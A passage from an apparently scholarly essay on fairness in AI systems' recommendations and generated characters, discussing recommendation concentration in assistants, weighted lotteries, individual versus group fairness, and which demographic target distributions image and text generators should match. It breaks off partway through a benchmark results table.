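Companies might avoid lotteries by each adopting a different model of about the same accuracy. An employer can select 10 people from 25 qualified applicants in over 3.2 million ways, all equally good by its standard, so the models' selections could vary widely. But when Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on healthcare decisions in *Allocation Multiplicity*, the equally good models they sampled produced only an unrepresentative part of the possible variety, and many of the same people kept losing. One reason is that the models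 learn from similar data, which can lead all of them to rate the same qualified people as risky.

### What AI assistants recommend now

Recent audits find that AI assistants' recommendations vary a great deal from one request to the next, but mostly within a small group of names. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. The study measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either, so two lists of five products that share two would overlap by 25%. The average overlap between repeated answers was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the study counted differently worded names for the same phone as different products.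 Yet 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", which gives users little reason to expect a different pick if they ask again.

This variation does not reach most of the market. For *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and collected 2,208 answers from four AI systems to questions about where to go. Repeated answers from the same system overlapped by only 22% to 45%, but 85.6% of the venues were never recommended. Distributing the 9,791 recommendations at random would have missed only about 13% of venues, although that benchmark is too simple because venues don't suit every request. A late-night bar, for example, is a bad answer for a family with children. Even among venues with at least fifty ratings, 72.6% were never recommended. Norly, which has a disclosed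 commercial interest in the subject, funded and conducted the study.

A venue's chance of being recommended seems to depend more on how well documented it is than on how good it is. In Pitenin's data, venues with their own website had nearly twice the odds of a recommendation, after adjusting for other factors. Star ratings had no detectable effect on whether a venue appeared, though they helped explain which venue came first. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports a similar pattern in US cities. Recommended restaurants had three to five times as many reviews as a typical restaurant, but their ratings were at most a tenth of a star higher.

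Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested whether assistants leave out places to eat because they don't know about them. They gave five models a list of 100 real places in each of 304 US neighbourhoods, and asked each model to recommend ten of them to each of 320 invented users. On average, a model never recommended 41.5% of the list. If the recommendations had been drawn at random with equal probability, the chance of any given place being left out all 320 times would be less than one in a trillion. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the results reflect the models' settled preferences and don't measure sampling variation.

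All five models overlooked the same 18.8% of places, whereas Chen and colleagues would expect 2.0% if the models overlooked places independently. The gap may overstate how much bias the models share. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) studied agreement between models on multiple-choice questions and found that the apparent excess of agreement shrank greatly, and sometimes reversed, after accounting for some questions being harder than others. Similarly, five models may all skip a coffee counter because it is a poor answer to a request for a restaurant. Whatever the cause, customers would not find the places in that 18.8% by trying another of the five models.

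A lottery would be most appropriate when products are truly tied, but that is where the models come closest to a fixed default. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models almost always chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, and that this preference disappeared with any difference in quality. The favourites can also change for no reason that a seller could discover. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests of AI shopping agents, an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted large shares of purchases among the same products and switched the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top row.

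So the variation in these answers is not a fair lottery. Everybody with a claim should have some chance, but thousands of plausible venues never appear. Stronger claims should also get larger chances, and the variation does badly at this too, unless having a website strengthens a restaurant's claim. Jain and colleagues reject the natural inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery because nothing makes that inconsistency follow people's claims, and the same objection applies to a model's sampling.

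An average of 4.6 stars from 2,000 reviews is more reliable than the same average from 12. Even if review counts are evidence of quality, the uncertainty about venues with few reviews supports a draw under the rule of Singh and colleagues, because such a venue might be much better than it looks and so has a real probability of being among the best. The assistants tend to leave these venues out.

### What a draw costs, and what it owes the loser

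A lottery among everyone with some claim can produce much worse results than choosing the strongest candidate. If applicants' chances of doing a job well are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a large pool, choosing the top applicant succeeds almost every time. The claim-weighted lottery succeeds 67% of the time and an equal lottery 50%. The loss grows as places become scarcer, so it matters for a system that names five restaurants out of thousands.

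For this reason, and to answer Hooker's objection about lopsided claims, Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. An employer with ten interviews to give could invite the five strongest applicants and draw the other five from the next ten by weighted lottery. In their simulations, a version like this lowered the expected success rate by less than five percentage points. When claims followed a bell curve and a quarter of the candidates could win, it lowered the expected success rate by about 2% and, with more than two decision-makers, cut systemic exclusion by more than 20%.

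They then tested the idea on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, using an imagined programme with room for a quarter of them and meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predictions found the right people 63.3% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8%. They got better results by training eleven versions of a model on different samples of the data, accepting everyone whom all versions put in the top quarter, and filling the remaining places by a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected each person. With one kind of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

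Singh and colleagues also found small losses when they used Thompson sampling to randomize film rankings. Ranking quality fell by less than one percentage point in their main test and by at most 2% under the most extreme conditions. They then built a paper recommender for a 2020 computer science conference and gave 248 attendees randomized rankings and 213 the usual ones. Randomizing roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure, and attendees in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. There were no statistically significant differences in what attendees did next, but the groups were small. Attendees with the usual rankings read 3.7 abstracts on average, against 2.7 with the randomized ones, so the experiment can't rule out a noticeable loss.

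Ignoring a prediction loses something on average, because even a weak prediction is better than none. The loss is small for candidates near the cut-off, where the predictions are so uncertain that they barely distinguish one person from another. Jain and colleagues go a little too far in suggesting that some of the apparent loss is an illusion because the predictions were never as precise as they looked.

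A rejected applicant may also object that chance is no reason to turn anyone down. Singh and colleagues answer that strict rules often have the same fault. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is "essentially random tie-breaking", but an employer can defend it by pointing to the rule. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish deliberately controlled randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness, such as the effect of a random setting chosen before training. An applicant rejected because of such a setting will probably never find out.

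*Allocation Multiplicity* argues that using a single good model isn't arbitrary, because the model serves the employer's purposes. On that view, the unfairness comes from using the same model everywhere or ignoring people's claims. This seems right, and it means that a lottery doesn't give the loser of a single competition a better reason for losing than a ranking would. After a close draw, an employer can at least be as honest with the loser as the doctors who tossed a coin. But a claim-weighted lottery between people who scored 80 and 60 would pick the lower scorer 43% of the time, and that result would be much harder to explain to the loser if the scores had little room for error.

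The complaint is also weaker when the same people compete repeatedly. Singh and colleagues point out that one coin toss between equal candidates is fair ex ante (judged by the chances beforehand) but not ex post (judged by the result). Over many tosses, each candidate wins about half the time, so the results become roughly fair too. A long series of draws is also easier for outsiders to check than a single one.

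### Whether anyone can claim a recommendation

All of this assumes that the people an AI system might recommend have claims. Jain and colleagues think that some claims arise only once there is something to allocate. The best candidate has no claim to work at a company without a vacancy, but may have one based on merit when a vacancy opens. This is plausible for job applicants. The employer invited them to compete and they spent time applying, so they can expect the employer to consider them properly, even if it uses an AI system for the first round.

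A duty to randomize is less plausible for restaurants. A diner doesn't owe any restaurant a visit, and a friend who recommends the same noodle bar to everyone wrongs nobody. An assistant acting for the diner should not acquire a duty the diner never had. The assistant has far more influence than a friend. Chen and colleagues estimate that if 10% of dining decisions followed the models' recommendations, an average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and an average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. But a famous critic can also shift a lot of revenue between restaurants, and doesn't owe every restaurant a review.

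A restaurant might have a more modest claim, which is that the system should not ignore it for reasons unrelated to the request. Better research would satisfy this claim as well as a lottery would, and would serve the diner better. When restaurants are really tied, Stone's argument about bad reasons still supports a lottery over habitually choosing the best-known one.

Charities fall in between. The people they serve may need help badly, but it is unclear whether they have a claim on this particular donor, who might reasonably support many other causes. If one charity does much more good with $100, the assistant should name it. If two seem equally good, a random draw can divide the money between them across many donors, which it cannot do with a kidney. Suppose 10,000 people each give $100 to the charity the assistant names. A fixed default would send the whole $1 million to one charity,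 while an independent 50/50 draw for each donor would give each charity about $500,000, with a standard deviation of $5,000.

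## Fairness to one person and fairness across many outputs

Random draws can divide many donors' money almost evenly between two charities, although each gift goes entirely to one of them. How fair this looks depends on whether one considers a single gift or all of them. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Population-level fairness, which computer scientists usually call group fairness, concerns the overall shares across many decisions or outputs. Researchers developed both ideas for decisions about real people, such as loan applicants, so it isn't obvious that either applies to a picture of an invented CEO.

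### Similar people, similar chances

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. One of their examples is a company that decides which credit cards to show to visitors on its website. In their scheme, the system first gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and then draws the outcome. Let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities for person *x*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how much two people differ for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

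*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *D* is the distance between two sets of probabilities. In words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves do. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One way to measure *D* is to add up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halve the total:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

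A firm cut-off violates the condition, because applicants just above and just below it have chances of 100% and 0% however alike they are. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues note that when people's features vary continuously, the only non-random rules that satisfy the condition give everybody the same answer. Dwork's scheme needs randomness so that chances can change gradually from one person to the next.

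Whether a system counts as fair depends on the distance *d*. Lecturers at Duke University warn their students that any system counts as fair under some choice of *d*. Dwork and colleagues want *d* to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it.

A system can also meet the condition trivially, by giving everybody the same probabilities. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar applicants similarly, but capable applicants still have grounds to complain. An image generator that draws every CEO as a man also meets the condition, because everyone who types the request has a 100% chance of getting a man.

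Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. Statistical parity, a common standard for group fairness, holds when the people who receive an outcome have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Dwork and colleagues prove that their Lipschitz condition ensures parity between two groups only if the groups are already similar as measured by *d*. *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) shows that, under mild assumptions, reaching parity with the least loss of accuracy breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the predictions had parity to begin with. Adding enough noise satisfies both standards, but Xu and Strohmer object that this turns the decision into a lottery in which qualifications no longer matter. That objection is serious for an employer, but it does not apply to an invented CEO, who has no qualifications.

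### Equal chances and opposite results

Suppose two identical applicants each have a 50% chance of a loan, and the bank makes a separate random draw for each. Half the time, only one gets the loan, so their results are unequal ex post even though their chances were equal ex ante. Dwork's condition concerns only the chances.

The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic defence of the ex ante view in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* describes his example, which has one good, two people and two possible states of the world. Under the first policy, person 1 gets the good in one state and person 2 gets it in the other. Under the second, person 1 gets it in both. One person ends up with the good either way, so comparing totals gives no reason to prefer either policy when the states are equally likely. Diamond preferred the first because it gives person 2 a "fair shake".

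Eyal rejects this in *Against Fair Chances*, arguing that fairness does not apply directly to how prospects and risks are distributed and that equal prospects have no worth in themselves. Spiekermann takes a position in between, requiring both fair chances and a good reason that can be given to the loser afterwards.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) observes that a randomized system may treat the same person differently on different occasions. An applicant with a 30% chance of approval who applies four times has a 76% chance of being approved at least once. One technical remedy is for the bank to draw a single random threshold between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose chance is at least that high. Each person's chance stays the same, but identical people always get the same result.

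The drawback is that everybody's result depends on one randomly drawn threshold. If every applicant has a 50% chance, the bank approves all of them or none. An earlier method gives different kinds of applicant separate thresholds, which keeps the approval rate steadier. But Wu and colleagues prove that this method can treat near-identical people almost as differently as separate coin tosses would. Their compromise makes similar people likely to share a threshold.

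If an image generator makes one random draw and applies it to every user, the result is a fixed default chosen by coin toss. If the coin landed on "man", a million users asking for a picture of a CEO would see only men. Giving every user the same result therefore rules out variety across their pictures. A loan applicant has reason to insist on the same result as other similar applicants, because the loan matters to them. Most users have much less reason to mind that a stranger's picture of a CEO looks different from theirs.

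### Whether a single output can be an error

A loan applicant exists before the bank makes a decision, but an invented CEO has no sex or ethnicity until the system assigns them. Zheng and colleagues examine thirteen standard fairness criteria and find that none determines what the demographic shares of invented characters should be. Most require something that is missing here, such as an existing person, a group membership known in advance or a true outcome to compare with the decision. Because the system is asked to invent someone rather than identify or predict a real person, no single output can get that person's identity wrong. Across many outputs, however, some kinds of people may recur and others never appear. Zheng and colleagues conclude that demographic fairness should be evaluated on the distribution of outputs.

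On this view, the distribution shares out "representational possibility", meaning the possibility of appearing as a CEO in the society the prompt names, rather than the chance of becoming one. Zheng and colleagues add that a lopsided distribution does not prove unfairness unless someone justifies a target distribution and explains why departures from it are unfair. Their reasoning fails when the input depicts a real person, as in a blurred photograph.

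Zheng and colleagues' argument covers who the character is, but not how the system portrays them. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a failure if "CEO" produces only one gender, and also if images for "female CEO" are more sexually explicit than those for "male CEO". A single sexualized picture can be objectionable even if it isn't part of a pattern.

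An output with no errors might still wrong somebody. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a test for individual unfairness in which a small set of cases should be enough to prove the unfairness and identify who was mistreated. For example, a rejected student might point to a friend who got in with lower grades. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) similarly ask evaluators to specify the harm or benefit and the reasons that could justify distributing it unequally.

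Suppose two users make the same request, and one user's output depicts a man and the other's a woman. This is evidence of mistreatment only if one of the outputs is worse for the user who got it. A user who doesn't care which they get has lost nothing, and one who wanted the other output can usually ask again easily. Users would have a better complaint if the system guessed their sex and changed the odds based on that guess, or if requests for "a female CEO" failed more often than requests for "a CEO". Hao and colleagues propose measuring the gap between those two failure rates.

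If an AI system draws a company head as a man, that one picture takes nothing from any particular woman, and she could not show that it should have been of a woman. A million such pictures might still harm women by giving the impression that they don't run companies, and Zheng and colleagues cite media research that treats such patterned absence as a harm. The pattern can be wrong even if no single picture is. Each picture changes the share of men by only a millionth, but whoever sets the probabilities controls the whole share and is therefore responsible for the pattern. This supports the conclusion that evaluators should judge the distribution.

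The audience's position is harder to fit into the argument, because people see only what users publish, and that can be unbalanced even when the system's outputs are balanced. One picture in a textbook with 100,000 readers may matter more than a thousand pictures that users delete. Users' preferences can also skew what gets published. If a generator shows men and women equally often and offers four pictures at a time, 94% of the sets contain at least one man, so if every user preferred men, 94% of the published pictures would show men.

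### What four pictures can show

Hao and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, *H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of outputs that show group *i*. Entropy is zero when every output shows the same group and highest when all groups are equally common. Their experiment used four images per prompt, far too few to estimate a generator's shares from one prompt. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says more generally that nobody can expect group fairness to show up in only a few decisions.

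A generator that draws men and women equally often still returns four pictures of the same gender 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>). If it draws women 33% of the time, which Zheng and colleagues give as their share of current US chief executives, it returns four men about 20% of the time (0.67<sup>4</sup>).

| Pictures | 50% women: all one gender | 50% women: no women | 33% women: no women |
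|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6 in a million |

If a million users each get four pictures from the even generator, about 62,500 of them see only men and about as many see only women. A screenshot of four male CEOs is therefore weak evidence of bias. The 33% generator is about three times as likely as the even one to produce four men, and a generator that draws only men is 16 times as likely.

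Thirty pictures are much more informative. In the CEO test by Zheng and colleagues, even the least lopsided model produced 23 women out of 30. A generator equally likely to produce a man or a woman would produce that many women or more only about 0.3% of the time. In their larger benchmark, they gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for how far its shares were from a target distribution. The lowest score was 0.508, while chance alone could give a model that perfectly matched the target a score of up to about 0.03.

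Hao and colleagues suggest that a system could require a minimum entropy and generate more pictures when a set falls short. However, requiring every set to be mixed can change the overall shares. Suppose a generator draws women 33% of the time, and the system discards every single-gender set and starts again. All-male sets are much more common than all-female ones, so the share of women rises to 40%. Anyone who wants both mixed sets and a particular overall share has to correct for this.

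### Fairness over one long sequence

Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, treat an image generator as a service that answers one user after another, and judge the whole sequence of images. They first remove irrelevant images, such as motorcycles, and keep those that show, for example, a successful business leader of recognizable gender. They then define three standards, each stricter than the one before:

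- Every group appears at least once.
- Every group keeps reappearing.
- Every group reappears within a fixed number of images, *β*, of its last appearance.

A sequence of outputs can meet these standards merely because some users typed "female business leader". Cheng and colleagues therefore also define a generator's inherent fairness, which must hold when prompts don't specify such details.

The strictest standard limits how long a group can be absent but only loosely limits its share. With *n* groups, *β* must be at least *n*, and when it equals *n* the groups must take strict turns. When *β* is larger, the shares of the most and least common groups can differ by as much as 1 − *n*/*β*. With two genders and a *β* of 5, the shares could be 80% and 20%. With four ethnic groups and a *β* of 50, one group could have 94% and the others 2% each.

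A fair coin fails this standard, even though some very unequal sequences pass. If *β* is 5, five men in a row break the rule, and an independent 50/50 generator produces such a run about 16 times in every 1,000 images. A larger *β* only delays the failure. *Towards Responsible AI* describes an alternative that limits the difference between the groups' shares after every *N* decisions. This controls the shares more directly, though independent draws can still exceed the limit when *N* is small.

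Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the image generator DALL·E 3 on sequences of at least 40 images. For "successful business leader", the smallest *β* that both genders met was about 5, close to what independent 50/50 draws would produce, since the longest run of men in 40 such draws is usually four or five. For "poor person", women were so rare that the figure was between 13 and 20, which requires a run of at least twelve men. Chance is a poor explanation for this, because an even generator would produce such a run in fewer than 1% of sequences of this length.

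They also built a system that enforces the limit. It keeps a countdown for each group, resets it when the group appears, and adds an instruction to the prompt when the countdown is close to zero. In their example, *β* is 50 and the model has drawn 47 Asian business leaders in a row. The system then prompts the model to draw a Caucasian, a Latino and an African American leader for the next three requests.

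### Balancing each user's pictures

A system that remembers its earlier outputs could balance them across all users or within each user's own requests. The table compares the second method with several kinds of random draw, for a million users who each ask for four CEOs. In the last row, the system prepares two men and two women for each user and shuffles the order.

| Method | Chance that a given picture shows a man | Users who see only one gender | Men among all the pictures |
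|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for everybody | 50% | 100% | 0% or 100% |
| One draw for each user | 50% | 100% | About 50% |
| One draw for each picture | 50% | About 12.5% | About 50% |
| Shuffled balanced set for each user | 50% | 0% | Exactly 50% |

All four methods give each user the same chances before any draw, so they fare the same under Dwork's condition. The second method is fair across the population even though every user sees a completely lopsided set. Balancing each user's set prevents that but barely changes the overall share, because millions of independent draws already come out almost exactly even. Balancing therefore benefits users who want variety more than it benefits women as a group or the wider audience.

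Balancing each user's pictures can distort the overall share of men and women if the first picture is not random. Suppose every user's sequence starts with a man and then alternates. If half the users ask once and half ask twice, two-thirds of all the pictures show men.

Balancing across all users raises a different problem, because one person's odds then depend on what earlier users received. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, study this kind of dependence with a bank that is still learning whom to lend to. Their stricter standard, fairness-across-time, requires the bank to treat similar applicants similarly whenever they apply, so it may have to repeat an early mistake forever. Their weaker standard, fairness-in-hindsight, only requires the bank to treat each applicant at least about as well as similar earlier applicants, so it can start with small loans and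 increase them as it learns.

The enforcement system of Cheng and colleagues gives users different odds, which violates the stricter standard if different odds count as different treatment. After the system produces its 47th Asian leader, the next user has no chance of getting another, even though the request is the same. The weaker standard doesn't help, because it assumes some outcomes are better than others, as a larger loan is better than a smaller one. If users don't care which leader they get, the changing odds harm none of them. The operator could avoid the problem by correcting the model's probabilities, so that independent draws produce the right shares without any memory of earlier outputs.

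Memory is easier to justify when the same people have claims in a short series of draws. If the friends who disagree about a film and bowling ask for a decision on four weekends, independent coin tosses have a 12.5% chance of giving the same side its way every time. Shuffling two film nights and two bowling nights guarantees each side two wins, and gives both sides the same chance on each weekend as long as nobody knows the order in advance.

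## Matching real frequencies or weighting groups equally

An instruction to randomize is incomplete without probabilities. A generator is randomizing whether it makes a CEO male 95% of the time or 50% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues asked six language models for a CEO in the United States, women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of the country's current chief executives and 49.8% of its residents, and weighting the sexes equally would give them 50%. One could also decide that no particular share is right.

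Frequency matching gives each kind of output a probability equal to its share of a real population, called the reference population. Equal weighting gives every category the same probability, whatever its real share. A corrective target deliberately gives some group more than its real share. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviews the research on image generators and concludes that its targets are "largely undefended". Researchers tend to adopt equal shares or official statistics as if either were fair by definition.

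The choice changes the verdict on a model. Zheng and colleagues measure the distance from a target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *q<sub>a</sub>* be the share of outputs in category *a*, *P<sub>a</sub>* the share in the target, and *m<sub>a</sub>* the average of the two. The score is

½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *q<sub>a</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*q<sub>a</sub>* / *m<sub>a</sub>*) + ½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P<sub>a</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*P<sub>a</sub>* / *m<sub>a</sub>*)

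Each sum measures how far one set of shares lies from the average of both, and a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The score is 0 when the outputs match the target exactly and 1 when the two have no category in common. The table gives the score for three possible models.

| Target | Women in the target | Score if 77% are women | Score if all are women | Score if all are men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
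| Current chief executives | 33.0% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Equal categories | 50.0% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A model that writes only women is as far from the resident population's sex ratio as one that writes only men, but the model that writes only men is much closer to the workforce's ratio. Matching the resident population and weighting the sexes equally give almost the same target, so the dispute over sex is mainly about whether to match the workforce. For ethnicity and religion, all three targets can differ widely.

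### Matching the workforce

The case for matching the workforce is that the outputs, taken together, then accurately show who does the job. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed what people believed about the real make-up of groups, so a generator that showed mostly female CEOs could mislead users about how many CEOs are women. Matching would also correct some of the exaggeration in present systems. In one audit that Smith and colleagues describe, "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training data. In another, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics.

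The main objection to matching real frequencies is that a workforce share results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and the share alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Suppose that women would hold 40% of chief executive jobs under fair conditions. A generator that matches the actual 33% copies the shortfall, which cannot be detected from the 33% figure alone. Zheng and colleagues add that a character of any sex can accurately portray a CEO's work.

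This shows that accurate statistics are not enough to justify a target, but it doesn't show that matching them is always wrong. Zheng and colleagues reject workforce shares only as the default for an ordinary request. They accept them when a user says they are simulating a labour market or reconstructing a historical scene.

Matching real frequencies also requires choosing which workforce to match. The 33.0% figure covers everyone counted as a chief executive in the US labour force survey. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) puts the share of women at about 10% among the heads of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. A picture of "a CEO" could show the head of either kind of firm, so two targets that differ by a factor of about three could both count as matching reality.

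### Matching the population

Zheng and colleagues prefer to match the resident population. They argue that statistics only describe a population, and that anyone who turns them into a target for a model has to defend four commitments. For the American CEO, theirs are as follows:

1. **What the shares describe, and for what use.** They judge the mix of invented main characters across many outputs, since no single output is an error, and they treat it as a portrayal of present-day society.
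2. **Whose representation counts.** They count the residents of the place that the prompt names. The job title tells the model what the character does, but it does not restrict the relevant public to people who already have that job.
3. **How to divide the representation.** They give every resident equal weight, because nobody has defended a reason to count some residents for more than others. Each category then gets its share of the population.
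4. **How to measure the shares.** They use census and survey data with each country's own categories, and set no target where the data are unsuitable.

The resulting target is the same for every job, so about half of American CEOs, nurses and cleaners should be women. Calling a departure from this target unfair also requires accepting that unfairness is distance from the best-justified target, and that this target is close enough to the best one. Zheng and colleagues concede that they have not shown it is close enough, because they have not examined every other population and rule that someone might defend.

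The second commitment seems the weakest. The prompt names a job and a place, and Zheng and colleagues admit that its wording doesn't require interpreting the place as the public. They list other possible populations, including citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language and the people exposed to the system. "Draw a CEO" names no place, so someone has to supply one before there is a population to match. Residents also include children, who cannot be CEOs. Counting them barely changes the figure for sex, but it matters for ethnicity wherever younger generations are more diverse.

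The argument also applies only to roles in which people want to see themselves. Being depicted as a CEO is plausibly a benefit, but no group wants its full share of pictures of thieves. Smith and colleagues mention an audit in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin. The complaint in that case is that the group appears too often. For such roles, a group's share of the population works better as an upper limit than as an entitlement.

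Another drawback of matching real frequencies is that small groups nearly disappear. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.19% of US residents in the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use. If a generator matched that share, 83% of batches of 100 pictures would include none of them.

### Weighting categories equally

Equal weighting keeps small groups visible, needs no statistics or reference population, and appeals as a way of treating groups as equals. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test nine image generators on 246 prompts, including a doctor, a Harvard student and a thief, with 100 pictures per prompt. The paper notes that official statistics could serve as the target, but simply assumes that every group should be equally common.

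Jin and colleagues let each group deviate from its target by up to a fifth, so men can make up 40% to 60% of the pictures. Even DALL·E 3, the most balanced of the nine for gender, exceeded this limit, with an average deviation equivalent to a 68/32 split. Smith and colleagues single out the study for stating how large a deviation is acceptable, which most studies don't do. The limit comes from the four-fifths rule, under which two groups differ substantially if the smaller count is less than four-fifths of the larger, but it is looser than that rule. A 40/60 split passes Jin and colleagues' test but would fail the four-fifths rule, because 40 is only two-thirds of 60.

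The best objection to equal weighting is that the result depends on the choice of categories. If the categories are "White" and "Asian", each gets half of the pictures. If someone splits "Asian" into "South Asian" and "East Asian", each of the three categories gets a third, so the Asian share rises to two-thirds and the White share falls to a third. Neither the population nor anyone's claim to appear in a picture has changed. Similarly, adding a third gender category to "man" and "woman" would reduce the share of women from a half to a third.

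Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues make a related point about systems that restore blurred photographs, using the same groupings, in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021). One fairness standard requires the system to restore people as members of their own group at the same rate for every group. Jalal and colleagues prove that no system can meet this standard for both groupings at once if the blurred images do not fully distinguish South Asians from East Asians. A system can meet a different standard under every grouping, one that only requires the restored faces to have the same demographic shares as the originals. Matching invented people to the population has the same advantage, because if 6% of residents are Asian, the shares of the subgroups still add up to 6% after the category is split.

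The table shows how large the effect can be when equal weighting is applied to the ethnic categories that Zheng and colleagues take from the US and Canadian censuses. It counts six Canadian categories as Asian (South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, Korean and Japanese) but not West Asian, which has its own category.

| Census | Categories in the list | Asian categories | Asian share of residents | Asian share under equal weighting |
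|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 1 | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Canada | 13 | 6 | 16.4% | 46.2% |

Under equal weighting, people whom the Canadian census classes as "not a visible minority" would appear in 7.7% of the pictures, although they make up 73.5% of residents. Almost all Egyptians are Muslim (95%) or Christian (5%), but the list of religions for Egypt has seven categories, so 71% of Egyptian characters would be neither.

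Zheng and colleagues describe the problem as a choice between treating categories equally and treating people equally. In the US list, equal weighting gives White residents and Pacific Islanders the same total, so each Pacific Islander counts for about 300 times as much as each White resident. A group that hardly ever appears may need more help than one that appears everywhere. That could justify giving extra weight to that particular group, but it doesn't justify giving equal shares to whatever categories a census office happens to list.

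### Over-representing a group on purpose

A corrective target is chosen explicitly for that reason. Richter and colleagues connect such targets with two philosophical defences of affirmative action: Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that it compensates people for exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel's argument that it can serve the common good without injustice. They also cite a suggestion that temporarily overrepresenting a group, for example in advertisements, could draw attention to discrimination. If the stereotype of a male CEO discourages women from seeking the job, a generator that showed women as 60% of CEOs might weaken the stereotype faster than one that showed them as half.

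Zheng and colleagues do not oppose such targets, but they point out that wanting a correction does not determine its size. One simple version multiplies each group's population share by a weight:

*P*<sub>corr</sub>(*a*) = *ω<sub>a</sub>* *P*(*a*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *ω<sub>b</sub>* *P*(*b*)

If everyone else has a weight of 1, a weight of 3.9 raises the target for a group that makes up 10% of the population to about 30%, while a weight of 2 raises it to about 18%. Someone has to justify the chosen weight, which groups get a higher one, and who appears less often as a result. Small groups are not necessarily disadvantaged, and a national minority may be a regional majority, so a standard bonus for small groups would often help the wrong people.

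A corrective target also conflicts with the argument from true beliefs. If viewers treat pictures as evidence, a generator that shows 60% women may lead them to think the barriers to women are gone. Showing a group more often also doesn't guarantee a better portrayal, since the generator could still give its members stereotyped roles.

The 77% to 100% figures don't seem to come from a correction that someone built into the models to make up for women's exclusion from jobs. In a smaller test with nurses, engineers and CEOs in four countries, Zheng and colleagues found that women made up 57% to 99% of the characters when the prompt left gender open. The figure was above 95% for three of the six models, so most of their nurses were women too, which no such correction would require. A correction is defensible when someone has stated its purpose and size, and nobody has done that for these models.

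### What changes when the target is swapped

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called AP-Bench to see how much depends on the target. It gives each of six models the same 8,640 tasks, for 51,840 outputs in total. The tasks combine 12 places, six jobs, two formats (stories and character sketches) and two kinds of prompt, with 30 repeats of each combination. The first kind of prompt leaves out demographic details. The second instructs the model to state the character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any answers. The main results come from the second kind, because with the first kind the models rarely mentioned any of these details except gender.

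Another language model labelled the characters. One of the researchers checked 432 outputs by hand and found that the labels had an average precision of about 90%. The main score averages the divergences for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Gender has a separate score because the population figures record sex rather than gender.

| Model | Score against population shares | Score against equal categories | Average change in the individual scores |
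|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
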